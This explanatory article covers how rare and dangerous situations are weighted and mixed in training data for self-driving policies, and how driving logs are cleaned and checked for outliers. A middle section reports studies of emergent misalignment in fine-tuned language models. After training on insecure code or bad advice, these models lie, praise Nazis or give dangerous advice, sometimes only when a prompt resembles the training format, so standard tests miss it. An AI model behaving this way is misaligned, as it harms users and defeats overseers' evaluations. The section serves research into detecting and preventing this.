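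This weighting works well for simple models, but Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that its effect on deep networks fades as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly influenced how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the two. Byrd and Lipton also compared 17 different weightings, using the majority vote of networks trained from nine random starting points for each. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 votes agreed on a test image. Individual networks with the same class weights but different starting points agreed slightly less, at 78 per cent, although majority voting smooths out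 chance differences that remain in this second figure.

The likely explanation comes from earlier proofs about linear networks. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce its loss further by making all its outputs more extreme. Almost all the remaining loss then comes from the few examples closest to the boundary between the classes, and the boundary ends up where the margin on both sides is widest. That position depends on where the examples lie, so weighting or repeating an example doesn't change the final boundary.

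Removing photographs of one class changed the predictions, and weights meant to correct the resulting imbalance failed to do so. If driving policies behave the same way, repeating the same ten emergency stops a thousand times may eventually have little effect, while collecting more emergency stops would make a lasting difference. However, these experiments all used classification tasks, so Waymo's experiments with sampling rates are more direct evidence about driving.

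Weights should matter most when the same input sometimes comes from an emergency and sometimes doesn't, because no policy can fit all of those records. If the policy receives only the speed and gap, many records are identical, so the weights still have an effect. Camera images are rarely identical, so a large network can memorise the right answer for each one. Byrd and Lipton tested a similar case by giving 5 per cent of the photographs in each class the wrong label. The networks could still fit every training label, and the weights again had little effect.

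Some common settings restore part of the effect, including L2 regularisation, which penalises large values inside the network, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. So the strength of the correction depends on settings that engineers usually choose for other reasons.

Stopping training early also preserves some of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, but engineers usually stop after three or four. The weights would probably still have an effect at that point, though perhaps not of the intended size.

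Later theory supported and refined the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, derived the fading effect from the way gradient descent favours wide margins. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training stops after a limited number of steps, the benefit of weighting depends on both how the weights change the margin and how well they balance the training data against the data in use.

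### When ordinary driving is missing altogether

All of these corrections require at least some ordinary driving in the training set. If the set contains 999 emergencies and one ordinary moment, the ordinary moment gets a weight of 999 and each emergency about 0.001, so that one record carries 99.9 per cent of the total weight. If the speed sensor was stuck at that moment, one faulty record would largely determine how the car drives on ordinary roads.

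If the data contained no ordinary moments, computing the weight would mean dividing by zero. Every record would show hard braking, so a policy that fit the data perfectly might brake hard everywhere or do something else on an open road, since nothing in the data rules out either. A company with only emergency data would have to record or simulate ordinary driving, just as Pomerleau had to create the missing views from the edge of the road.

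### Making rare events common in a simulator

Engineers can set how often emergencies happen in a simulator, so they know exactly how far that rate differs from the real one. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) corrects for this difference when estimating a policy's value, meaning its expected total reward. If the simulator raises a rare event's probability from ε to ε̂, each rare outcome gets a weight of ε/ε̂ and each normal outcome gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 gives weights of 0.002 and 1.998, the same as in the half-and-half data.

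Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 and happens in one of every 1,000 trials, so the expected penalty is 1 per trial. A run of 1,000 trials at the natural rate has a 37 per cent chance of containing no crash, which would make the estimate zero. If the simulator causes a crash in half of the trials, each crash is given a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002, and so adds 2 to the total instead of 1,000. A run of 1,000 trials then contains about 500 crashes, and the estimate is typically within about 0.03 of the correct value.

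A rate of one half isn't always best, so as the algorithm learns, it increases the share of rare events until that share roughly matches their contribution to the total value. In one test, a policy built and maintained a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. Each link failed about once every 1,460 days, and undelivered traffic incurred heavy penalties. The algorithm settled on a failure about every 54 days, 27 times the natural rate. Its estimate converged quickly, while the standard method fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

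The method requires that engineers know the real rate of the rare event and that the event doesn't depend on the policy's actions. Both requirements are hard to meet in driving. The policy may have no effect on whether a child runs into the road, but a car that follows too closely has more emergencies than one that keeps its distance.

Like oversampling, learning from each step can reduce the number of trials needed. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that, in systems with a finite number of states, methods that learn this way can estimate rare events with far less data than counting them directly. Suppose a dangerously short gap occurs in one of every 1,000 moments and leads to a crash one time in 1,000. The crash rate is then one in a million, and estimating it by counting crashes takes many millions of moments. A method that learns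 from each step can estimate the two probabilities separately, each from far more examples, and multiply them.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In real traffic, an emergency depends on what several drivers do over several seconds, so a simulator needs more than one adjustable rate. It also has to simulate a great deal of uneventful driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* reports that an average US driver has about 1.9 crashes per million miles. Showing that an automated vehicle is as safe as a human driver could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

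The method trains the vehicles around the one being tested. These background vehicles normally drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them may cut in or brake in a way that makes a crash more likely. A neural network learns when this should happen and with what probability. Standard reinforcement learning failed because uneventful moments far outnumbered the few informative ones.

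Dense reinforcement learning makes three changes to the training data:

1. It estimates for each moment whether a crash is possible within a short time, such as a second.
2. It removes all moments in which a crash is not possible.
3. It joins the remaining moments together, so that the reward at the end of a drive passes directly from one critical moment to the one before it.

A moment when no manoeuvre can affect the chance of a crash adds random noise to training but contributes nothing on average. Feng and colleagues proved that, for their method, removing such moments reduces the noise without biasing the result. They removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps, including every step of 80.5 per cent of the drives. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all of the data made no progress.

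A test environment full of aggressive drivers exaggerates the crash rate, so each crash needs an importance weight. If a background vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of cutting in where a human driver would have a 0.01 per cent chance, a resulting crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. If a drive includes several such manoeuvres, the method multiplies their weights. The weighted crash rate then has the same expected value as the rate in simulated natural traffic, provided that the test environment can produce every crash that natural traffic could. Weighting cannot account for a type of crash that never occurs in the tests or make up for missing ordinary driving.

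In a simulation of a two-lane motorway, the unweighted crash rate was about 20,000 times the natural one. Estimating the real rate to within 30 per cent took about 91,000 tests on average, while natural traffic required 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car reacting to virtual traffic on two tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. Across all tests, the speed-up ranged from about a thousand to a hundred thousand times. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a summary from the University of Michigan, reports a 99.99 per cent reduction in test miles.

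These figures describe how quickly engineers can measure a vehicle's safety, and the vehicle's own policy doesn't improve during the tests. Feng and colleagues suggested that the near misses could also help to train vehicles, but left that for future research. Training would be harder than testing, because the background vehicles in a test can follow recorded human behaviour whenever nothing critical is happening, while a driving policy trained only on the critical moments would still need other data to learn ordinary driving.

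### Language models trained on narrow data

Unusual training data can also change behaviour in situations that look nothing like it. The clearest evidence comes from language models, which learn to continue text and so act as policies that map a conversation to a reply. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. That set may contain no ordinary conversation, although the model learned from plenty of it earlier.

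In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model afterwards praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and apparently neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

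Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers to the same questions caused no such problems. The researchers generated these answers artificially. When they used text written by people instead, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary mistakes in human data may therefore be less harmful than a set of consistently bad answers.

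To find out why the behaviour spread, Wang and colleagues used a second network to split the model's internal activity into interpretable features. One feature was most active in text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned replies, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. They suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with everything else those characters would say. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for a shared cause. Fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions, although the resulting misalignment varied considerably between questions.

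An obvious remedy is to mix in ordinary data. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and changed only the proportion of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but not until 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The feature linked to questionable characters was already more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the model still passed every test of its behaviour.

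A model that passes those tests may still have the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mix. They then repeated the questions, adding an instruction to format the answer as Python code. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mix, 22.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and with 90 per cent, 25.0 per cent were. The figures for GPT-4.1, a later model, were 31.2 and 43.3 per cent.

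Training on ordinary conversations had taught the models how to behave in them. Because these conversations looked nothing like code, the models could easily tell the two kinds of data apart by format, and they still behaved badly when prompts resembled the code. A second experiment used only recipes, so that good and bad examples had the same format. The fish recipes, 20 per cent of the total, all contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other recipes were harmless. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

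Training on requested insecure code was not harmless in every test. When Dubiński and colleagues worded their questions like the teaching requests in the training data, 7.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, though GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

In these tests, training on ordinary data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Afterwards, 0.1 per cent of its answers were still misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned, but that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary conversations, after which 0.41 per cent of its answers with the Python instruction were still misaligned. This is far below the 22 to 25 per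 cent after mixing, but the original model gave no misaligned answers.

The choice of ordinary examples also matters. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on four sets of bad answers, adding 5 per cent of ordinary data to each. They either picked the ordinary examples at random or chose those that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. They left refusals out of the chosen examples because refusals had made the model's answers less coherent. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, from a single training run each.

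| Bad answers about | No ordinary data | 5% random | 5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Adding random examples sometimes made the model less coherent. After training on bad security advice, 26 per cent of its general answers were incoherent with random examples, 19 per cent without any ordinary data and 15 per cent with selected examples. Neither kind of ordinary data removed the behaviour that the model had learned directly from the bad answers. With the selected examples, 21.7 per cent of answers to legal questions were still misaligned, compared with 22.7 per cent without them. Kaczér and colleagues wanted to preserve this narrow behaviour, because a company that sells fine-tuning has to let customers teach a model unusual tasks. But if a developer's data contained bad legal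 advice by accident, adding ordinary examples would leave most of the resulting behaviour in place.

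## What do driving experiments show about adding rare and dangerous situations?

Base rates suggest that a policy trained on too many emergencies will brake needlessly, but only experiments can show how large this effect is in a network trained on real traffic. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, ran an early large experiment.

### Waymo's ten buckets

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) used more than 14,000 hours of driving from Waymo's vehicles, cut into over five million ten-second segments. Most of the driving was uneventful. In a random sample, the Waymo car was the only road user moving in about half of the segments. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to matter.

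To find the more demanding segments, Bronstein and colleagues used simulations that Waymo runs anyway. When Waymo's engineers develop a new planner (the industry's name for a policy that chooses a car's path), they let it drive through recorded segments in a simulator and look for collisions and near misses. Bronstein and colleagues trained a network to predict these outcomes from the recording alone, using 5,600 segments in which a planner had caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which none had. The simulations covered several planners, so the network's score should depend more on the situation than on one planner's weaknesses. The team then sorted the training segments by score into ten equal-sized buckets.

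The researchers trained the policies by imitation, combining behaviour cloning with a method called MGAIL. In MGAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's simulated driving from the recorded driving, and training adjusts the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. For each mix of buckets, the researchers trained ten policies from different random starting points. Every policy then drove 20,000 new segments in a closed-loop simulation, in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. These segments followed the natural mix, so most were easy.

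In the table, failures include collisions, leaving the road and taking a wrong route. Progress is the distance covered along the route as a percentage of the distance in the recording.

| Training data | Collisions (%) | All failures (%) | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46 | 3.33 | 81.2 |
| Random tenth | 1.50 | 3.28 | 81.1 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 5.91 | 81.9 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 3.10 | 78.0 |
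| Hardest hundredth | 1.39 | 3.66 | 79.4 |
| Hardest and easiest tenths | 1.28 | 2.94 | 80.0 |
| Gradual schedule | 1.25 | 2.92 | 80.5 |

Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, so collecting more ordinary driving would probably have achieved little. Training on the easiest tenth nearly tripled the collision rate, while using the hardest tenth reduced it, but the cars also covered less distance.

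The gradual schedule began with all ten buckets equally likely. By the end of training, the hardest bucket supplied about 35 per cent of the examples and the easiest about 1 per cent. This reduced collisions almost as much as training on the hardest tenth alone, and it lowered progress by less than one point. The fall in collisions from 1.46 to 1.25 per cent is only about twice its standard error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

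Training on the hardest tenth of the data involved a trade-off that doesn't show in the averages. On the hardest test segments, these policies had far fewer collisions than policies trained on a random tenth. On easier segments they did no better and sometimes worse, and they were especially prone to leaving the road or taking the wrong route. Adding the easiest bucket back largely solved this problem, although it doubled the amount of training data.

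The loss of progress may be larger when other drivers react. In a further test on busier segments, some of the other vehicles responded to the policy instead of repeating a recording. Policies that drew 57 per cent of their examples from the hardest bucket failed in 2.1 per cent of these segments, compared with 3.1 per cent for policies trained on a random tenth of the data, but they covered 75.5 per cent of the recorded distance, compared with 84.6 per cent. In the main test, the distance covered by the two groups had differed by half a percentage point. Bronstein and colleagues did not determine the cause.

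The experiments also tested importance weights to correct for upsampling. In one variant, the policy's current loss on each bucket determined how often that bucket was sampled, and the hardest bucket soon supplied at least 75 per cent of the examples. The collision rate was 1.06 per cent without correction, 1.47 per cent with a half-strength correction, and 1.99 per cent with weights that fully restored the natural mix. The fully corrected policy did worse than one trained without upsampling. Milder upsampling produced the same ranking.

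Byrd and Lipton had found that such weights lose their effect on deep classifiers, but here the weights were clearly harmful, possibly because the few easy segments then carried very large weights, which makes training noisy. The 1.06 per cent figure may be partly due to luck, since it is the lowest of 15 such variants on the same test segments.

### A difficult segment is seldom an emergency

Segments last ten seconds, so an average car meets one from the hardest tenth about every 100 seconds, and few of these can be emergencies. The score predicts whether an unfinished planner would have a collision or near miss in simulation, and the recording car may have passed through without braking hard. These simulated outcomes were so rare that Bronstein and colleagues had to discard most of the harmless segments to train the scoring network. Their results therefore mainly concern demanding everyday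 traffic. The hardest hundredth comes closer to real danger, and training on it alone produced more failures than training on everything, though those policies also had only a tenth as much data as the other variants.

A stricter definition counts an unusual event only if it changed what the car did. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to collect 20,000 clips, so a person standing near the road would count only if the car braked, stopped or changed lanes in response. A vision-language model, which can interpret video, first rated the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10. Human experts then checked every clip rated 5 or higher and rejected about 18 per cent of them, which shows that an automatic search for rare cases can also bring in many ordinary ones. The rule also leaves out dangers that the recorded driver should have reacted to but missed.

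### Rewarding safety as well as imitating drivers

Under pure imitation, a car may get almost no penalty for clipping a parked van, because it followed nearly the same path as the human driver. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) therefore combined behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning, in a method called BC-SAC. The reward penalises the policy for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and the penalty grows as the car gets closer. The study used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and the same difficulty score as Bronstein and colleagues.

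The table shows the percentage of test segments with a collision or a departure from the road, averaged over three training runs.

| Method and training data | Hardest 1% | Hardest half | All segments | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all data | 9.74 | 5.14 | 4.35 | 99.0 |
| Cloning, hardest tenth | 5.79 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL, all data | 7.28 | 3.40 | 2.48 | 99.6 |
| MGAIL, hardest tenth | 4.21 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
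| BC-SAC, all data | 3.72 | 2.64 | 3.35 | 95.3 |
| BC-SAC, hardest tenth | 2.59 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

Training on the hardest tenth of driving segments improved every method's performance on the hardest segments. On those segments, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than MGAIL, the best method that didn't use a reward. Across all segments, however, MGAIL did slightly better than BC-SAC.

The paper does not report a separate failure rate for easy driving, but the table also allows an estimate. If half of all segments are easy, the failure rate on them is twice the overall rate minus the rate on the hardest half. When training uses only the hardest tenth, this estimate rises from about 1.6 to 2.7 per cent for MGAIL and from 3.6 to 4.6 per cent for cloning. MGAIL's overall rate barely changed because it failed less often on hard segments but more often on easy ones. These estimates are rough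 because the test sets came from different recordings and the results varied a lot between runs.

For BC-SAC, the same calculation gives about 4 per cent with either training set, which is more than on the hard half. The simulator may account for part of this. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method on hard segments. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures and 6 of the MGAIL failures, a recorded vehicle ran into the policy's car after that car had left the recorded path. A vehicle that only replays a recording cannot brake for a car that slows down ahead of it, so this kind of test can count cautious driving as a failure.

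BC-SAC also lost the most progress. It covered 95.3 per cent of the recorded distance after training on all data and 87.6 per cent after training on the hardest tenth, although the first figure varied widely between runs. The reward did not include progress, so it did not penalize slowing down. In a separate experiment, adding a small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance without a major loss of safety. Engineers may therefore be able to recover some of the lost progress without changing the data.

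Training on only the hardest 1 per cent of the data was worse for all three methods. Cloning then failed on 6.85 per cent of all segments, and BC-SAC covered just 75 per cent of the recorded distance.

### Generated cut-ins and sudden braking

Recorded driving contains too few real emergencies for this kind of selection, so some researchers generate them. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a harmless traffic scene and change one other vehicle's path just enough that it cuts in with a short gap or brakes suddenly. They then compute a response for the policy's own car, allowing it to react only once the danger is visible. The policy learns to imitate this response, so engineers rather than human drivers decide what the right reaction is.

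The researchers fine-tuned Diffusion Planner, a published planner, on a mix of recorded driving from its original training data and generated scenes, which made up one ninth of the examples. The main tests used 616 critical scenes from the same generator and the 559 harmless scenes from which the critical ones had been made. A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or left the drivable area.

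The table gives averages over three training runs. The change in progress is measured against the planner that received no added scenes, as a fraction of the distance the recorded driver covered. The last column gives the share of harmless drives in which the car braked harder than 3 metres per second squared.

| Added scenes | Failures, critical (%) | Failures, harmless (%) | Change in progress | Hard braking (%) |
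|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 5.4 | – | 0.8 |
| Harmless originals | 40.5 | 4.9 | +0.013 | 0.5 |
| Generated dangers | 34.0 | 3.3 | −0.011 | 0.6 |
| Same dangers, 1.5-second gap | 26.7 | 1.8 | −0.037 | 0.5 |
| 1.5-second gap, harder braking ahead | 24.2 | 1.8 | −0.042 | 0.6 |
| Rival generator, 1-second gap | 28.2 | 2.5 | −0.026 | 0.5 |
| Rival generator, 1.5-second gap | 21.7 | 1.6 | −0.045 | 0.8 |

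With the dangerous situations added, the car braked hard in harmless scenes as often as before or slightly less, although the base-rate argument gives reason to fear it would do so more. It also failed less often in those scenes. The distance it covered fell slightly, by up to about 4 per cent of the recorded driver's distance. The added situations were a modest share, one ninth, and the vehicle that cuts in or brakes is visible to the planner, which is much stronger evidence of danger than a shadow between parked cars.

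How the car responded in the training examples mattered more than how the danger was generated. In the original examples, the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead was typically 0.84 seconds, or about 17 metres at 72 kilometres per hour. When Zeng and colleagues required a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 30 metres, failures on almost the same set of dangers fell by 7.3 percentage points. With a rival generator, raising the gap from 1 to 1.5 seconds reduced failures by 6.5 points. In both cases, the car also made less progress in harmless scenes. Their own generator reached its lowest failure rate, 24.2 per cent, only with both the longer gap and harder braking by the vehicle ahead.

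In the rival generator's responses, the car kept its distance from the start of the scene, before any danger appeared. Planners trained on its one-second examples drove slightly slower even before the other vehicle began its maneuver. Responses that start only when the danger is visible are fair in a test, but training on them cannot teach a car to leave room in advance.

Zeng and colleagues warn that their test is biased against the planner that received no added scenes. They kept only critical scenes in which either that planner or the original one failed or came within 4.6 metres of the other vehicle. A different planner of equal skill would fail in different places and could look better on these scenes, so the fall from 36.8 to 34.0 per cent may be partly due to the selection. The fall from 40.5 per cent for the planner given the harmless original scenes to 34.0 per cent for the one given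 the generated dangerous scenes is more reliable, because neither planner influenced the choice of test scenes.

A weaker generator produced only 101 valid scenes, so the researchers repeated them to make up the same one-ninth share. Each scene appeared about 11 times as often as one from the set of 1,121, and failures on critical scenes rose to 45.0 per cent. This is consistent with repetition of a few emergencies being no substitute for collecting more, although the two sets also differed in other ways.

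The training experiment covered only motorway cut-ins and braking by the vehicle ahead. Zeng and colleagues also ran the planners on 60 recorded drives from the original dataset and found no change in failures and almost no change in progress. Sixty drives could show a serious loss of ordinary driving skill, but they are too few to detect one extra failure per thousand drives.

### Simulated hard cases

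Simulation can also fill gaps in real driving data. In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) added 47,553 simulated samples to 28,130 real ones, making 63 per cent of the training data simulated. The simulated samples included 13 kinds of hazard, such as pedestrians stepping into the road, and far more night driving, rain and turns than the real data. For comparison, they also created simulated data with the ordinary mix of conditions.

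On turns, the planned path was on average 1.32 metres from the human driver's path after training on real data alone, 1.21 with the ordinary simulated mix and 0.64 with the hard mix. On straight roads, which are easier, the average distance fell from 0.59 metres with real data alone to 0.55 with the hard mix and 0.50 with the ordinary mix. The gains depended on the network, however. VAD, an older planner, did not improve on turns when given the same simulated data.

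The difficult test conditions were night, rain and turns, none of which is an emergency. The test was also open-loop, meaning it only compared plans with recordings. Two later studies suggest that this limitation matters. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turned recorded scenes into realistic-looking dangerous ones with matching evasive manoeuvres. In a separate closed-loop test, training on these scenes reduced the collision rate of SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent. The benefit varied between planners, and better predictions in open-loop tests did not always bring an equal gain in safety.

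*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a method that searches for dangerous situations in which a particular planner fails. Training on these situations reduced closed-loop collision rates by 16 to 18 percentage points, compared with 2.8 to 4.2 points for training on more conventional examples of recovery. For one of the two planners, the conventional methods scored better in an open-loop test of dangerous scenes. Performance in ordinary driving fell only slightly, but that test compared planned paths with recorded ones, so it could miss errors that build up during a drive.

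*RCG* (2025) used real crashes to shape the behaviour of simulated opponents. Policies trained against these opponents in closed loop completed 9.2 per cent more of their drives on average. Many papers in this field report their main result as a higher success rate against aggressive opponents, which doesn't measure how the same policy behaves in calm traffic.

### How large should the share be?

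The shares in these studies are hard to compare because they count different things. Bronstein and colleagues reached 35 per cent at the end of their schedule, counting segments that make up 10 per cent of normal driving. Zeng and colleagues used one ninth, counting sudden dangers that an average driver seldom meets. They chose that share on separate validation scenes and report no results for a larger one, so we cannot tell from their work at what share ordinary driving would get worse.

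*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) varied the ratio of ordinary to collision data and tested both kinds of driving. Too little ordinary data made the planner worse on ordinary scenes, while too much meant it gained little from the collision data. *RAD-2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a planner trained with reinforcement learning. Training only on scenes chosen for safety made the planner less efficient, training only on scenes chosen for efficiency made it less safe, and a mixture gave the best balance.

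The best mix may also change as the policy learns. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for good mixes by trial and error. They trained ten policies on different mixes of simulated scenes for 25,000 steps each, then scored them on separate scenes. They started the next round with the best policies and with altered or recombined versions of the best mixes. After 12 rounds, they condensed the successful mixes into a fixed six-stage schedule that others can use without repeating the search.

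The schedule started with dense traffic, moved on to smoother driving and then to fast, busy roads, and spent its last 50,000 of 300,000 steps on calm, well-spaced traffic, so it did not become steadily harder or more dangerous. Waymo's gradual schedule, by contrast, ended with its hardest examples. The two results may not contradict each other, because Waymo's policies learned by imitation, while these were trained from scratch with reinforcement learning.

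On test scenes from the same dataset as the training scenes, policies trained with the new schedule collided in 13.2 per cent of drives, compared with 18.2 per cent for the natural mix, 15.2 per cent for a conventional easy-to-hard order and 16.2 per cent for a method that keeps generating dangerous scenes. On a second dataset, the new schedule's collision rate was 21.9 per cent, close to the natural mix's 22.2, while the method based on dangerous scenes had a lower rate of 20.0. The schedule's clearest gain there was in how often cars left the road, which was 5.3 per cent of drives instead of 9.4. The search used 3 million training steps, ten times as many as each of the policies it was compared with. All of these policies still crashed far more often than Waymo's did in its own simulator, so the schedule may help a policy that still drives poorly more than one that already drives well.

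## How is training data cleaned, and when do the tests miss?

Showing a policy a dangerous scene ten times as often also repeats any error in that scene ten times as often, so engineers have to check their records before choosing the mix of training scenes. They can start with checks of units, timestamps, physical limits, duplicates and missing values, which require only knowledge of the car and its sensors. Statistical tests come next, followed by checks of whole sequences and review by people. Each check relies on the earlier ones. For example, the checking software can't apply a maximum speed of 250 correctly while some files are in miles per hour. Engineers can undo mistakes if they keep a log of every change.

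### Checks that need no statistics

Engineers can find wrong units by comparing two records of the same quantity. If the speedometer log shows 30 while the satellite position shows the car covering 48 kilometres in an hour, the ratio of 1.6 suggests that the log is in miles per hour. They can check timestamps in a similar way, by comparing sensors. If the brake log's clock stamps every action 0.3 seconds late, a car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour covers 6 metres in that time. The driver then appears to brake 6 metres closer to a stopped lorry than he did, and a cloned policy learns to brake late. Later tests on the values would miss this error because every individual value is correct, but engineers can find it by lining up the brake log with the moment the speed starts to fall.

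Checks against physical limits catch impossible values, such as a negative gap between cars. But they would miss a false braking value of 9.5 m/s², because ordinary tyres on a dry road can slow a car at about 10 m/s².

Duplicates often arise when a car uploads the same drive twice. This doubles the drive's influence, and if one copy lands in the training data and the other in the test data, the policy is tested on a drive it was trained on. A car waiting at a red light also produces hundreds of identical records, so the check should compare vehicle and time as well as values. It can also miss copies that differ slightly. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues had this problem when they assembled *MacrOData* (2026), a collection of tables for testing outlier detectors. After an automatic duplicate check, they inspected 2,907 candidate tables by hand and found 1,300 that were relevant. Only 790 remained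 after they removed the duplicates that the automatic check had missed.

How to handle a missing value depends on why it is missing. Some loggers write 0 or 999 when they have no reading, and a policy would treat a gap of 0 to the vehicle ahead as a collision. A radar may also return nothing because there is no vehicle ahead, and filling in the average gap of, say, 30 metres would record a car on an empty road. Similarly, a missing test in hospital records may mean that the doctor saw no need for it. If a reading is missing between gaps of 40 and 36 metres, an engineer can fill in 38, but this can mislead because a policy on the road has to act before the 36 arrives. It is safer to fill in the value using only earlier readings, as the car will have to, and to add an input that marks the value as missing.

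### Three tests on ten braking values

Suppose ten records with the same speed and gap have passed all these checks, and they show the following braking, in metres per second squared:

1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.3, 0.8, 1.1, 9.0, 9.5

The best-known test uses the z-score, z = (x − mean)/s, where s is the standard deviation. It assumes that ordinary values follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, and a common rule flags any value whose z-score is above 3 or below −3. Here the mean is 2.69 and the standard deviation is 3.46, so 9.5 has a z-score of only 1.97, and the rule does not flag it. The two hard stops have raised the mean and, above all, the standard deviation, which the formula divides by.

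The rule cannot flag any value in a set of ten, not even a braking value of a million. The largest possible z-score among n values is (n − 1)/√n (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, 1993), which is 2.85 for ten values. A score above 3 needs at least 11 values.

This ceiling also appeared in a large industrial dataset. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, looked for slow disk drives in more than 45,000 storage groups of 14 drives each and found no z-score above 3.474. That limit is 13/√14, although the team that supplied the data thought physical constraints caused it. With k equal outliers, the ceiling falls to √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)), or 2.36 for two equally slow drives in a group of 14. A three-sigma rule would therefore miss both drives, in a system that loses data when a third drive fails.

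Tukey's fences instead use the quartiles Q1, which has about a quarter of the data below it, and Q3, which has about a quarter above it. The test flags every value below Q1 − 1.5(Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1). In the example Q1 is 1.0 and Q3 is 1.3, so the fences lie at 0.55 and 1.75, and both hard stops fall outside. The fences can be computed without assuming a normal distribution, but the false-alarm rate depends on the distribution. When the data are normal, the fences flag at least one value in about 20 per cent of samples of 10 and in 52 per cent of samples of 100. In large normal datasets they flag about 0.7 per cent of all records, or some 250 an hour for a car that logs ten records a second. Iglewicz and Hoaglin therefore treat flagged values as ones to investigate, not as proven defects.

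The third test replaces both parts of the z-score. It measures distance from the median and divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of all the distances from the median:

M = 0.6745 × (x − median)/MAD

The factor 0.6745 puts M on the same scale as a z-score when the data is normally distributed. The test assumes that more than half of the values are ordinary and that they are spread roughly evenly on both sides of the median. In the example, the median is 1.1 and the MAD is 0.15, so 9.5 scores 0.6745 × 8.4/0.15, or about 38, which is well above the cutoff of 3.5 that Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest.

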